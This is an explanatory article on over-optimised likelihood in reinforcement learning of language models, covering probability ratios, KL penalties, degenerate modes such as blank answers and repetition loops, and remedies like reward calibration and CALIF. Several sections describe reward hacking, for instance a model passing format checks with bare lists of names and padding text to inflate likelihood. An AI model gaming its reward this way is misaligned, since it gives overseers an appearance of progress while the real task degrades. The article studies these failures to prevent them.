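# Over-optimised likelihood in reinforcement learning of language models, and probability ratios as a safeguard

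## What do likelihood, reward and probability ratio mean here?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing writing. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes the well-graded responses more probable. Over-optimising likelihood refers to several failures in this later training, in which the probability of some text keeps rising after the text has stopped getting better, and the model ends up producing loops, stock phrases, very short answers, or the same few answers repeatedly. A common safeguard is to divide the text's probability by a second probability of the same text, often one from an earlier version of the model, and to use this ratio instead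 of the probability alone. Several such ratios are in use. They serve different purposes, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

### From tokens to a likelihood

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training:

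$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before that one. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The likelihood of a text is the probability that the policy assigns to it.

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.36, the product of the three. Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A 200-token response at 0.5 per token has a likelihood of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that this makes log-probabilities more practical for long texts. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the three-token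 answer has a log-likelihood of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

Adding a token can never raise the sum, so training a model to maximise it favours short texts and encourages early stopping. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives a per-token mean (−0.34 in the example), which allows comparison across lengths but can be raised by padding. Ten tokens at probability 0.5 have a mean of −0.69. Appending ninety tokens at 0.99, such as a repeated phrase, raises the mean to −0.08 although the original ten tokens are unchanged, so training to maximise the mean encourages padding.

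Researchers use both the sum and the mean, sometimes within one study. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained with the sum for two of their three methods and with the mean for the other, then reported means throughout. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms, because a single unexpected token, such as a synonym, can make the product very small. With token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the length-normalised product is 0.29 and the plain average is 0.68.

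### One round of training

A round of reinforcement learning starts with the current policy generating several responses to each prompt in a batch. A scorer then gives each response a number, called the reward. The scorer may be a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It may also be an ordinary program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, in which case the score is called a verifier reward.

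The advantage of a response is its reward minus a baseline, commonly the mean reward for the same prompt. Raw rewards mean little without such a comparison. Suppose four responses to one arithmetic problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek that is popular for reasoning tasks, also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which makes the advantages roughly 1.73 and −0.58. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out compares each response with the mean of the other three, which gives 1 and −0.33. Lambert shows that this is equivalent to subtracting the mean of all four and multiplying by a constant, here 4/3. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

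The update then changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, in proportion to

$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the second factor, the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that makes the response $y$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the model along that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The reward, in other words, sets only the sign and the size of the step. The quantity that actually moves is a log-likelihood, whatever the reward measures. Then the policy writes a new batch, and so on, often for thousands of batches.

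### When the score and the goal part ways

The scorer's number stands in for something harder to measure, such as helpfulness or sound reasoning, so researchers call it a proxy reward. A call centre also uses a proxy when it pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. Calls get shorter and the count rises, but customers ring back with the same problem. The equivalent in machine learning is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

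Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking model gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score itself is flawed. His examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repetition of rare tokens that a reward model overrates.

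In the rare-token case, the text is less predictable than normal writing. Likelihood inflation is the form of reward hacking in which text becomes more predictable but no better. Because the two change predictability in opposite directions, a safeguard that detects one may not detect the other.

Verifier rewards can have the same problem when the check is looser than what it was meant to test. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a point for correct formatting only when a response has exactly one reasoning block followed by one answer block, with no text outside them and a valid series of steps within the reasoning. A test for the step marker alone would give the point to any response that contained the marker.

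### Three things people call over-optimising likelihood

Sometimes the reward is the likelihood itself, meaning the probability that the model gives to a text. The text may be the model's own response or a reference answer fixed in advance. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers rewards equal to the probability of a reference answer, its log-probability, or its per-token mean log-probability, each computed after the model has written a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer). The two cases carry different risks because a policy can raise the likelihood of its own response by writing something easier to predict, but it can't change the wording of a reference answer.

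Likelihood also rises in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward doesn't depend on probability. Suppose that a problem has two correct solutions and that the policy writes one of them 60% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Both earn the same reward, but the common one is reinforced six times as often because it appears six times as often. The gap tends to widen from round to round. This shift of probability towards outputs that the model already favoured is called sharpening. It can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward, and it makes the model's outputs less varied.

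Preference training methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can work without fresh samples or a separate reward model. They start from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one, and they widen the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Shi and colleagues described what they call likelihood over-optimisation in this kind of training. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using three preference methods at six settings each, and compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of rivals such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood did not reliably win more comparisons, and sometimes they won fewer. Higher likelihoods tended to go with better recall of facts, while slightly lower ones went with more varied output and better results on open-ended prompts. When likelihood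 fell too far, the output became erratic.

A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Some of that improvement is expected anyway, because a curve with an extra free parameter always fits at least as well. The wins were also judged by a reward model, which is only a proxy for quality. It seems safe to conclude only that likelihood, once already high, is a poor guide to quality.

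### What the ratios divide by

A high probability alone doesn't show what made it high. Any competent model assigns a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is", with or without reinforcement learning. A probability ratio divides the probability of a text by the probability of the same text under another version of the model, or under another prompt. This cancels whatever the two have in common, so what the ratio measures depends on the choice of denominator.

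| Denominator: probability under… | Usual name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| the sampling policy, the version of the model that wrote the current batch | importance ratio | corrects for learning from samples that a slightly older version wrote, and shows how far the policy has moved on this batch |
| the reference policy, a frozen model, usually from before reinforcement learning | reference ratio | measures total drift since training began |
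| the same model without a hint or a chain of thought | varies (information gain, self-distillation signal) | measures how much the hint or the reasoning helps to predict a token, for use as a reward or to divide credit among tokens |

Dividing by the same model without a hint supplies a training signal, where the other two ratios act as restraints. *RLP* (2025) rewards a chain of thought by the log-probability of the next token of a text with the thought, minus its log-probability without it. If the thought lifts that token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. A token that was at 0.95 anyway and stays there earns nothing, so predictable filler does not pay. (The baseline in *RLP* is a moving average of recent versions of the model, so the match with "the same model" is only approximate.)

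Hints work in much the same way. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), the model rescores its own response after seeing information it lacked while writing, and the change in each token's log-probability becomes that token's advantage. *EviSD* (2026), which trains agents that use search, gives the hint less influence. The final outcome determines whether a token's probability should go up or down, and the log-ratio only adjusts the size of the update, within a fixed bound. Some caution seems warranted, since a token may fit the hint without having helped to solve the problem. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tests whether such scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

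The importance ratio and the reference ratio are different safeguards, but writers often confuse them because the vocabulary overlaps. Lambert once uses the word "reference", in quotation marks, for the policy that generated the samples, and elsewhere warns readers of his code that the old log-probabilities do not necessarily come from the reference policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) separate the two more clearly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. A penalty on drift from the reference policy is part of the objective, so it changes which policy counts as best, whereas limits on the importance ratio are part of the algorithm that searches for that policy and keep each step small.

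Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind, removes the incentive to push an importance ratio further once it leaves an interval around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Small changes can still add up over many rounds of training. If a one-token answer starts with a probability of 0.01 under the reference policy, and training raises that probability by a fifth in each of twenty rounds, the probability reaches about 0.38 and the reference ratio reaches 38. The importance ratio starts every round at 1 and never exceeds 1.2, so the limit never takes effect. According to Lambert, developers often take only one gradient step per batch, which leaves the limit nothing to act on, and many who train reasoning models have also dropped the reference penalty.

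### Drift as a single number

A reference ratio belongs to one output. To measure the drift of a whole policy, researchers average the logarithm of the ratio over everything the policy might write. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, gives for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

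To measure how far a policy has drifted, we take $P$ to be the current policy and $Q$ to be the reference policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

Suppose that only two responses are possible, "yes" and "no", that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and that training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The reference ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the divergence is

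$$0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

Exchanging the two policies in the formula gives 0.511, so the order matters. With the current policy first, the average is weighted by the current policy's probabilities, so a response that it has almost stopped giving contributes little. The divergence from this reference would reach its maximum of log 2, about 0.693, if the policy answered "yes" every time.

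## Why is the most probable text often bad text?

A policy that answers "yes" every time puts all its probability on one response. Most policies spread theirs over an enormous number of responses, and the most probable one is called the mode. Even for a good language model, the mode is often neither its best writing nor a fair sample of its writing. A biased coin shows why the most probable outcome can be unrepresentative.

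### One hundred heads in a row

Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and we flip it 100 times. Heads is the better bet on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row. Compare it with one particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. The two differ on 40 flips, and each of those flips favours the all-heads sequence by a factor of 0.6/0.4:

$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}} = 1.5^{40} \approx 11 \text{ million}$$

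Even so, nobody should expect to see 100 heads, which has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-23}$. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads make up about 97% of the probability.

The mean log-probability per flip is −0.51 for all heads and −0.67 for a sequence with 60 heads. The coin's entropy, which is its average unpredictability per flip, is 0.67. A long sequence almost always has a mean log-probability close to −0.67, and the sequences that do form the typical set. All heads is too predictable to be in this set. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, reports that searches for a language model's most probable text often produce outputs outside the typical set too.

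Ordinary writing contains an occasional name, figure or unexpected verb. Replacing each with the most predictable word would make the text more probable but remove much of its content. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) uses this to explain why very probable text is often dull, since in information theory a predictable word carries little information.

A run of heads is merely unusual, so the coin example doesn't explain why the most probable text can be plainly defective, such as a blank answer or an endless loop. Which of these defects scores highest depends partly on how we score the text.

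### Totals favour short answers and means favour loops

The table compares three possible answers to the same prompt. Each count includes the end marker, the token with which a model stops writing.

| Answer | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| blank: the end marker alone, at probability 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| short: 10 tokens at 0.5 | −6.93 | −0.69 |
| looped: 20 tokens at 0.5, then 80 repeated tokens at 0.99 | −14.67 | −0.15 |

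The short answer scores well above the looped one on the total but below it on the mean. Training that rewards likelihood will therefore encourage early stopping if it uses the total, or padding if it uses the mean.

The blank answer narrowly beats the short one on the total, although a model sampling from these probabilities would give it only once in a thousand attempts. The problem gets much worse when the proper answer is longer. If that answer had 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, a blank answer would need a probability of only $8 \times 10^{-31}$ to beat it.

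### Early searches for the mode

Finding the mode exactly usually takes too much computation, so developers approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which can miss the mode. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuations might have probabilities of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding then chooses A and finds a text with probability 0.30, but the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at each step. The number kept is called the beam width.

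In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared such methods with random sampling. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

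| Text | Perplexity | Average probability per token | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.08 | 0.36% |

The model assigned much lower probability to human writing than to its own greedy output. It is therefore unlikely that the search produced bad text because it missed well-written text with an even higher probability. Low-probability text isn't necessarily good either, since unrestricted sampling tended to produce incoherent text. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Its output came closest to human text in perplexity and scored best on a measure that combined human ratings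 with diversity.

One of their prompts, about unicorns in the Andes, produced both defects. With a beam width of 32, GPT-2 Large kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, it wrote nothing. Beam search ranks texts by their total log-probability, which tends to favour short ones, so a wider search is more likely to find the blank answer.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the mode, a machine translation model's most probable translation of a sentence. Each extra token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam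 search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search produced better translations because it missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences.

Dividing the total log-probability by length recovered most of the lost quality. On roughly half the test set, exact search scored 27.2 when it maximised the total and 36.4 when it maximised the mean, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Maximising the mean did not lead to runaway loops here, probably because Stahlberg and Byrne searched a limited range of lengths and a translation has to follow its source, constraints that don't apply to a story or a chain of thought.

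### Why repetition reinforces itself

In the table, the repeated tokens in the looped answer had a probability of 0.99. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how such high probabilities arise. The researchers gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After one repetition, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities rose with further repetition until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and greedy decoding produces such sentences.

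*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that the effect persists in models with up to 30 billion parameters. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

Copying is often the right prediction because documents repeat names and set phrases, but they rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in a Wikipedia corpus repeated the one before. Even so, an accurate model could learn to continue a loop once it had started. If one document in a thousand consisted of a single sentence repeated forever, and sentences in other documents repeated the previous one with probability 0.0002, then after one repetition there would be about an 83% chance that the document was one that repeated forever. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why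 Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found a similar effect when they trained small models on artificial puzzles. With one looping example per thousand in the training data, the probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

Whether a model escapes a repetition loop depends on the sampling method. If a ten-token phrase repeats at 0.99 per token, unrestricted sampling has about a 10% chance of leaving the loop on each pass. Greedy decoding stays in the loop as long as the loop's next token remains the most probable one. Nucleus sampling can get stuck too, because with a threshold of 0.9 it discards every alternative to a token whose probability has reached 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated phrases up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, the models could not leave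 the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the phrases tested. Under unrestricted sampling, they could leave it for every phrase.

### Model error, or a fact about distributions?

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded empty translations as a failure of the model, and some evidence supports this view. The most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of the sentences with a larger, better model, compared with 51.8% with a smaller one. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that better models would solve the problem for open-ended writing. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text will never be the most predictable text, however well a model learns to predict it.

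Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise. Suppose that there are $N$ equally good answers to a prompt, and that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad answers instead. A perfect model gives each good answer a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\epsilon/10$. A bad answer becomes the mode when

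$$\epsilon > \frac{10}{N + 10}$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the data would have to be bad before a bad translation became the most probable one. For a scientific abstract that could be written in $2^{100}$ ways, the threshold is $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, and no realistic amount of data cleaning would get below that. Samples from the model would still be fine, because almost all the probability lies on good answers.

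The most probable text can also be better than a typical sample. If every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a typical sample has about ten mistakes, but the most probable story has none. The most probable text is vulnerable to defects that come in few varieties, such as blank answers, refusals and copies of the prompt.

To test this account, Yoshida and colleagues searched for exact modes in several models, including LLaMA-7B, Meta's general-purpose model. LLaMA-7B's mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Better training data therefore helped a great deal, and most of the remaining empty modes were for open-ended requests, which have many good answers.

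In Yoshida and colleagues' translation experiments, the most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the model gave the empty translation a lower probability as the source grew. The probability of any one good translation fell even faster, because it was shared among more good translations. When they fixed the output length, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if they were long enough. This suggests that the number of good alternatives matters at least as much as the quality of the model in producing blank answers, and that a better model only raises the length at which they become the most probable output.

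The cause of loops is harder to identify. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes earlier experiments in which GPT-2 models repeated themselves more after training on more repetitive text. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because two models of similar size trained on the same corpus looped at different rates. Vera Zúñiga started each model from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. Because the models saw so little context, the test is weak evidence of how often either would loop in normal use.

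### Do current models still loop?

Several recent instruction-following models loop very little under greedy decoding. The problem has returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 consecutive tokens at least 20 times.

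| Model | Responses that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from responses written by QwQ-32B, yet it looped far more often. A perfect copy of the teacher's probabilities would loop equally often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. They propose the following mechanism. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Returning to an earlier step is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding now chooses it every time.

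One response from OpenThinker3-1.5B fits this account well. The model got stuck restating how a problem formed its two-letter words. When the researchers restarted it from just before the final loop, it looped again in all five attempts. QwQ-32B, given the same text, escaped in all five, so the most probable continuation under the better model was not a loop.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, removes most of the loops. Developers commonly recommend values between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teachers. Loops can also occur with default sampling settings. Chen and Wang found them in none of Qwen3-4B's prose responses but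 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

Exact repetition may also be a late symptom. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models restate the same idea in different words before they begin to repeat the text itself, so a check for repeated phrases will detect the problem late.

Pipis and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, as did Chen and Wang, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. There is little evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes looping better or worse. In Pipis and colleagues' one direct comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its greedy responses, and a version then given a light round of reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

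## What happens when a model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own text?

Training that rewards predictable text often ends in loops or some other degenerate output. Such rewards remain attractive because they take little compute and require neither correct answers nor human judges. It is unclear whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes looping more common.

The failure depends partly on which model computes the likelihood. If a frozen copy computes it, the model being trained can increase its reward only by writing text that the copy assigns a higher probability. A model that scores its own text can also increase its reward by concentrating its probability on whatever it already writes.

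### Scoring by a frozen copy

Language models learn from human text, but when they write, they build on their own earlier output, so mistakes accumulate. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. The average log-probability of the model's own text fell as the text grew longer, while human text showed no such decline. Further training on Wikipedia articles barely helped, so the researchers tried reinforcement learning with likelihood as the reward.

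The policy received the first 64 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and wrote up to 320 more. Its reward was the mean log-probability of the new tokens under $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the original model:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Training used PPO, with the importance ratio clipped to between 0.7 and 1.3 and no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The table shows results for texts of up to 700 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model judged whether a human had written each text.

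| Text | Mean log-probability per token | Average probability per token | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | −1.95 | 0.14 | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B before training | −2.28 | 0.10 | 20% |
| trained to maximise likelihood | −0.19 | 0.83 | 1% |
| trained to match human likelihood | −1.94 | 0.14 | 33% |

Maximising likelihood led the policy to write text that scored far higher than human writing. Given the opening of an article about the Alexander Briggs House in Illinois, it wrote that the house's design was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House, then copied out the opening again and continued in a loop. Repetition makes further repetition more probable, so the frozen copy of the model gave this text a very high score.

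PPO's limit on the importance ratio did not prevent the collapse, because repetitive text earned a higher reward on every batch and the small changes to the policy added up.

### Aiming for the score of human writing

The last row of the table comes from a repair that Rita and colleagues call Reward Calibration from Demonstration. Each Wikipedia opening already has a human continuation, $y_d$, and the policy now earns most when its own text gets the same score as that continuation:

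$$R_{\text{cal}}(x, y) = -\big(R(x, y) - R(x, y_d)\big)^2$$

If the human text scores −1.95, a loop that scores −0.19 receives a reward of −3.10, and an ordinary passage that scores −2.28 receives −0.11. The policy therefore increases its reward by raising the likelihood of its text only up to the human level, and raising it further reduces the reward.

The repaired policy stopped looping, and its likelihood stayed near the human level even beyond the length used in training. But a human-like likelihood is weak evidence of quality, since the judge still classified only a third of the texts as human-written. Rita and colleagues also found that choosing the sampling settings carefully gave similar results without reinforcement learning. They regard the judge's answers, which depended heavily on the wording of the question, as useful mainly for detecting extreme failures.

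The same fix works with other rewards, as long as a human example exists for every prompt. In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote movie reviews and was rewarded when a classifier rated them as positive. With this reward alone, the judge took 9% of the reviews for human writing. The calibrated reward raised this to 68%, and a KL penalty raised it to 74%, though Rita and colleagues had to search for a suitable coefficient for the penalty.

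Calibration controls only the scores it includes. In a summarisation task, the calibrated policy's summaries received an average score of 4.17 from a preference model, close to the human summaries' 4.14. But they averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the human summaries. Calibrating length as a second score reduced their average length to 39 tokens.

### Adding likelihood to a verifier reward

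Likelihood can also supplement a reward that measures something else. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied prompts that combine a request with constraints that a program can check. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A model trained only on the reward from these checks passed by writing the four names, each after the required symbol, without defining any of them.

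Most of the detailed tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Training on the verifier reward alone raised the share of prompts on which the model met the constraints from 22.22% to 41.44%. But its answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and their average quality, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 3.98 to 2.16 on a ten-point scale.

This is reward hacking, but it isn't likelihood inflation. The mean log-probability of the answers, computed by the reference policy from the request without its constraints, fell from −1.50 to −5.91. A bare list of names is an improbable reply to a request for definitions. A reward for likelihood therefore looks like a natural remedy, and Bayes' rule gives an argument for one. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response, then

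$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. A verifier reward leaves this factor out, so it gives the same score to a list of names and a list of definitions if both use the right symbols.

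The argument has a weakness when training maximises $p(y \mid x, c)$. A response drawn at random from this distribution would be a typical answer among those that meet the constraints, but the most probable response is a mode, which may be blank or repeat itself in a loop. The practical version also replaces the total log-probability with a per-token mean, $\ell(y)$. Bayes' rule does not apply directly to this mean, and padding can raise it.

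Yoon and colleagues tested the remedy by adding a small bonus for likelihood:

$$r = r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 \, e^{\ell(y)}$$

Here $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the fraction of constraints the response meets, and a response that meets none gets no bonus. The reference policy computes $\ell(y)$ from the request alone.

The mean log-probability of the answers rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, which was worse than with no bonus. The average length grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, close to the limit of 2,048. The share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71.3% in the original model's answers to 17.7% after training with the bonus.

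Padding alone could produce a change of this size. A 485-token answer with a mean log-probability of −1.50 per token would rise to −0.68 if it continued for another 1,192 tokens with an average probability of 0.71. Meanwhile, the policy met the constraints on 36.78% of prompts, up from 22.22%, so someone watching only the verifier's results would have seen an improvement.

The bonus was worth only about 0.02 at the original likelihood and 0.05 at the final one, while the verifier reward went up to 1. It could still do so much damage because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses. If all the responses to a prompt meet the constraints, the verifier reward cancels out and only the bonus distinguishes them. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation then makes small differences in the bonus count as much as large ones would.

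### A band of acceptable likelihood

Yoon and colleagues proposed CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) to prevent both the bare lists and the loops. Before training, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, the first from the request and the constraints, and the second from the request alone. The method then computes the mean log-probability of each response given only the request. The first response's value, $\ell_0$, becomes a lower bound, and the second's, $\ell_1$, an upper bound.

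A response between the bounds receives the verifier reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower bound receives the verifier reward without the bonus. A response above the upper bound receives no reward, even if it meets every constraint.

Suppose that the bounds are −1.5 and −0.9, and that three responses all meet the constraints. The two methods would reward them as follows.

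| Response | Mean log-probability | Reward with the likelihood bonus | Reward with CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare list | −5.0 | 1.001 | 1.0 |
| full answer | −1.2 | 1.030 | 1.1 |
| repetitive answer | −0.5 | 1.061 | 0 |

The likelihood bonus ranks the repetitive answer first, while CALIF ranks it last. The lower bound assumes that a trained response should fit the request at least as well as the old model's attempt. The upper bound assumes that the old model answers well when it has no constraints, so text that is even more predictable than that answer probably isn't better. This second assumption fails if the old model answers a request badly even without constraints.

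Sometimes the sampled lower bound is higher than the upper one. CALIF then gives no bonus, but it still withholds all reward above the upper bound.

Removing each bound in turn showed what it contributes. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Mean log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| verifier reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
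| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the policy wrote very short answers, much as it did with the verifier reward alone. Without the upper bound, answers became longer and more predictable. Quality fell, but much less than with the likelihood bonus, probably because a fixed bonus gives no extra reward for going further above the lower bound.

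CALIF gives up more than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction that the verifier reward produced, but much of that improvement was of little value. Yoon and colleagues examined prompts across the five model settings where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points after training on the verifier reward alone and by 0.28 points with CALIF.

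Every training run in the table also had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. To test whether a stronger penalty on the reference ratio could replace the likelihood bounds, Yoon and colleagues trained with the verifier reward and raised the coefficient as far as 0.05. At that value, quality returned to its original level of 3.98, but the model met the constraints on only 23.00% of prompts, up from 22.22%. The penalty had prevented most of the useful change along with the harmful change.

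A likely reason is that the two methods restrict different things. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from what the reference policy would write given both the request and the constraints, but the policy has to drift to meet constraints it used to miss. CALIF measures only how well the response fits the request, and the policy can change freely as long as that fit stays within the bounds. CALIF preserved quality at every bonus size from 0.001 to 1, and largely preserved it in a run with no KL penalty.

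The bounds depend on randomly sampled responses, but this seems to have little effect on quality. Quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04 when the researchers estimated the bounds from eight responses of each kind and made the band slightly narrower or wider.

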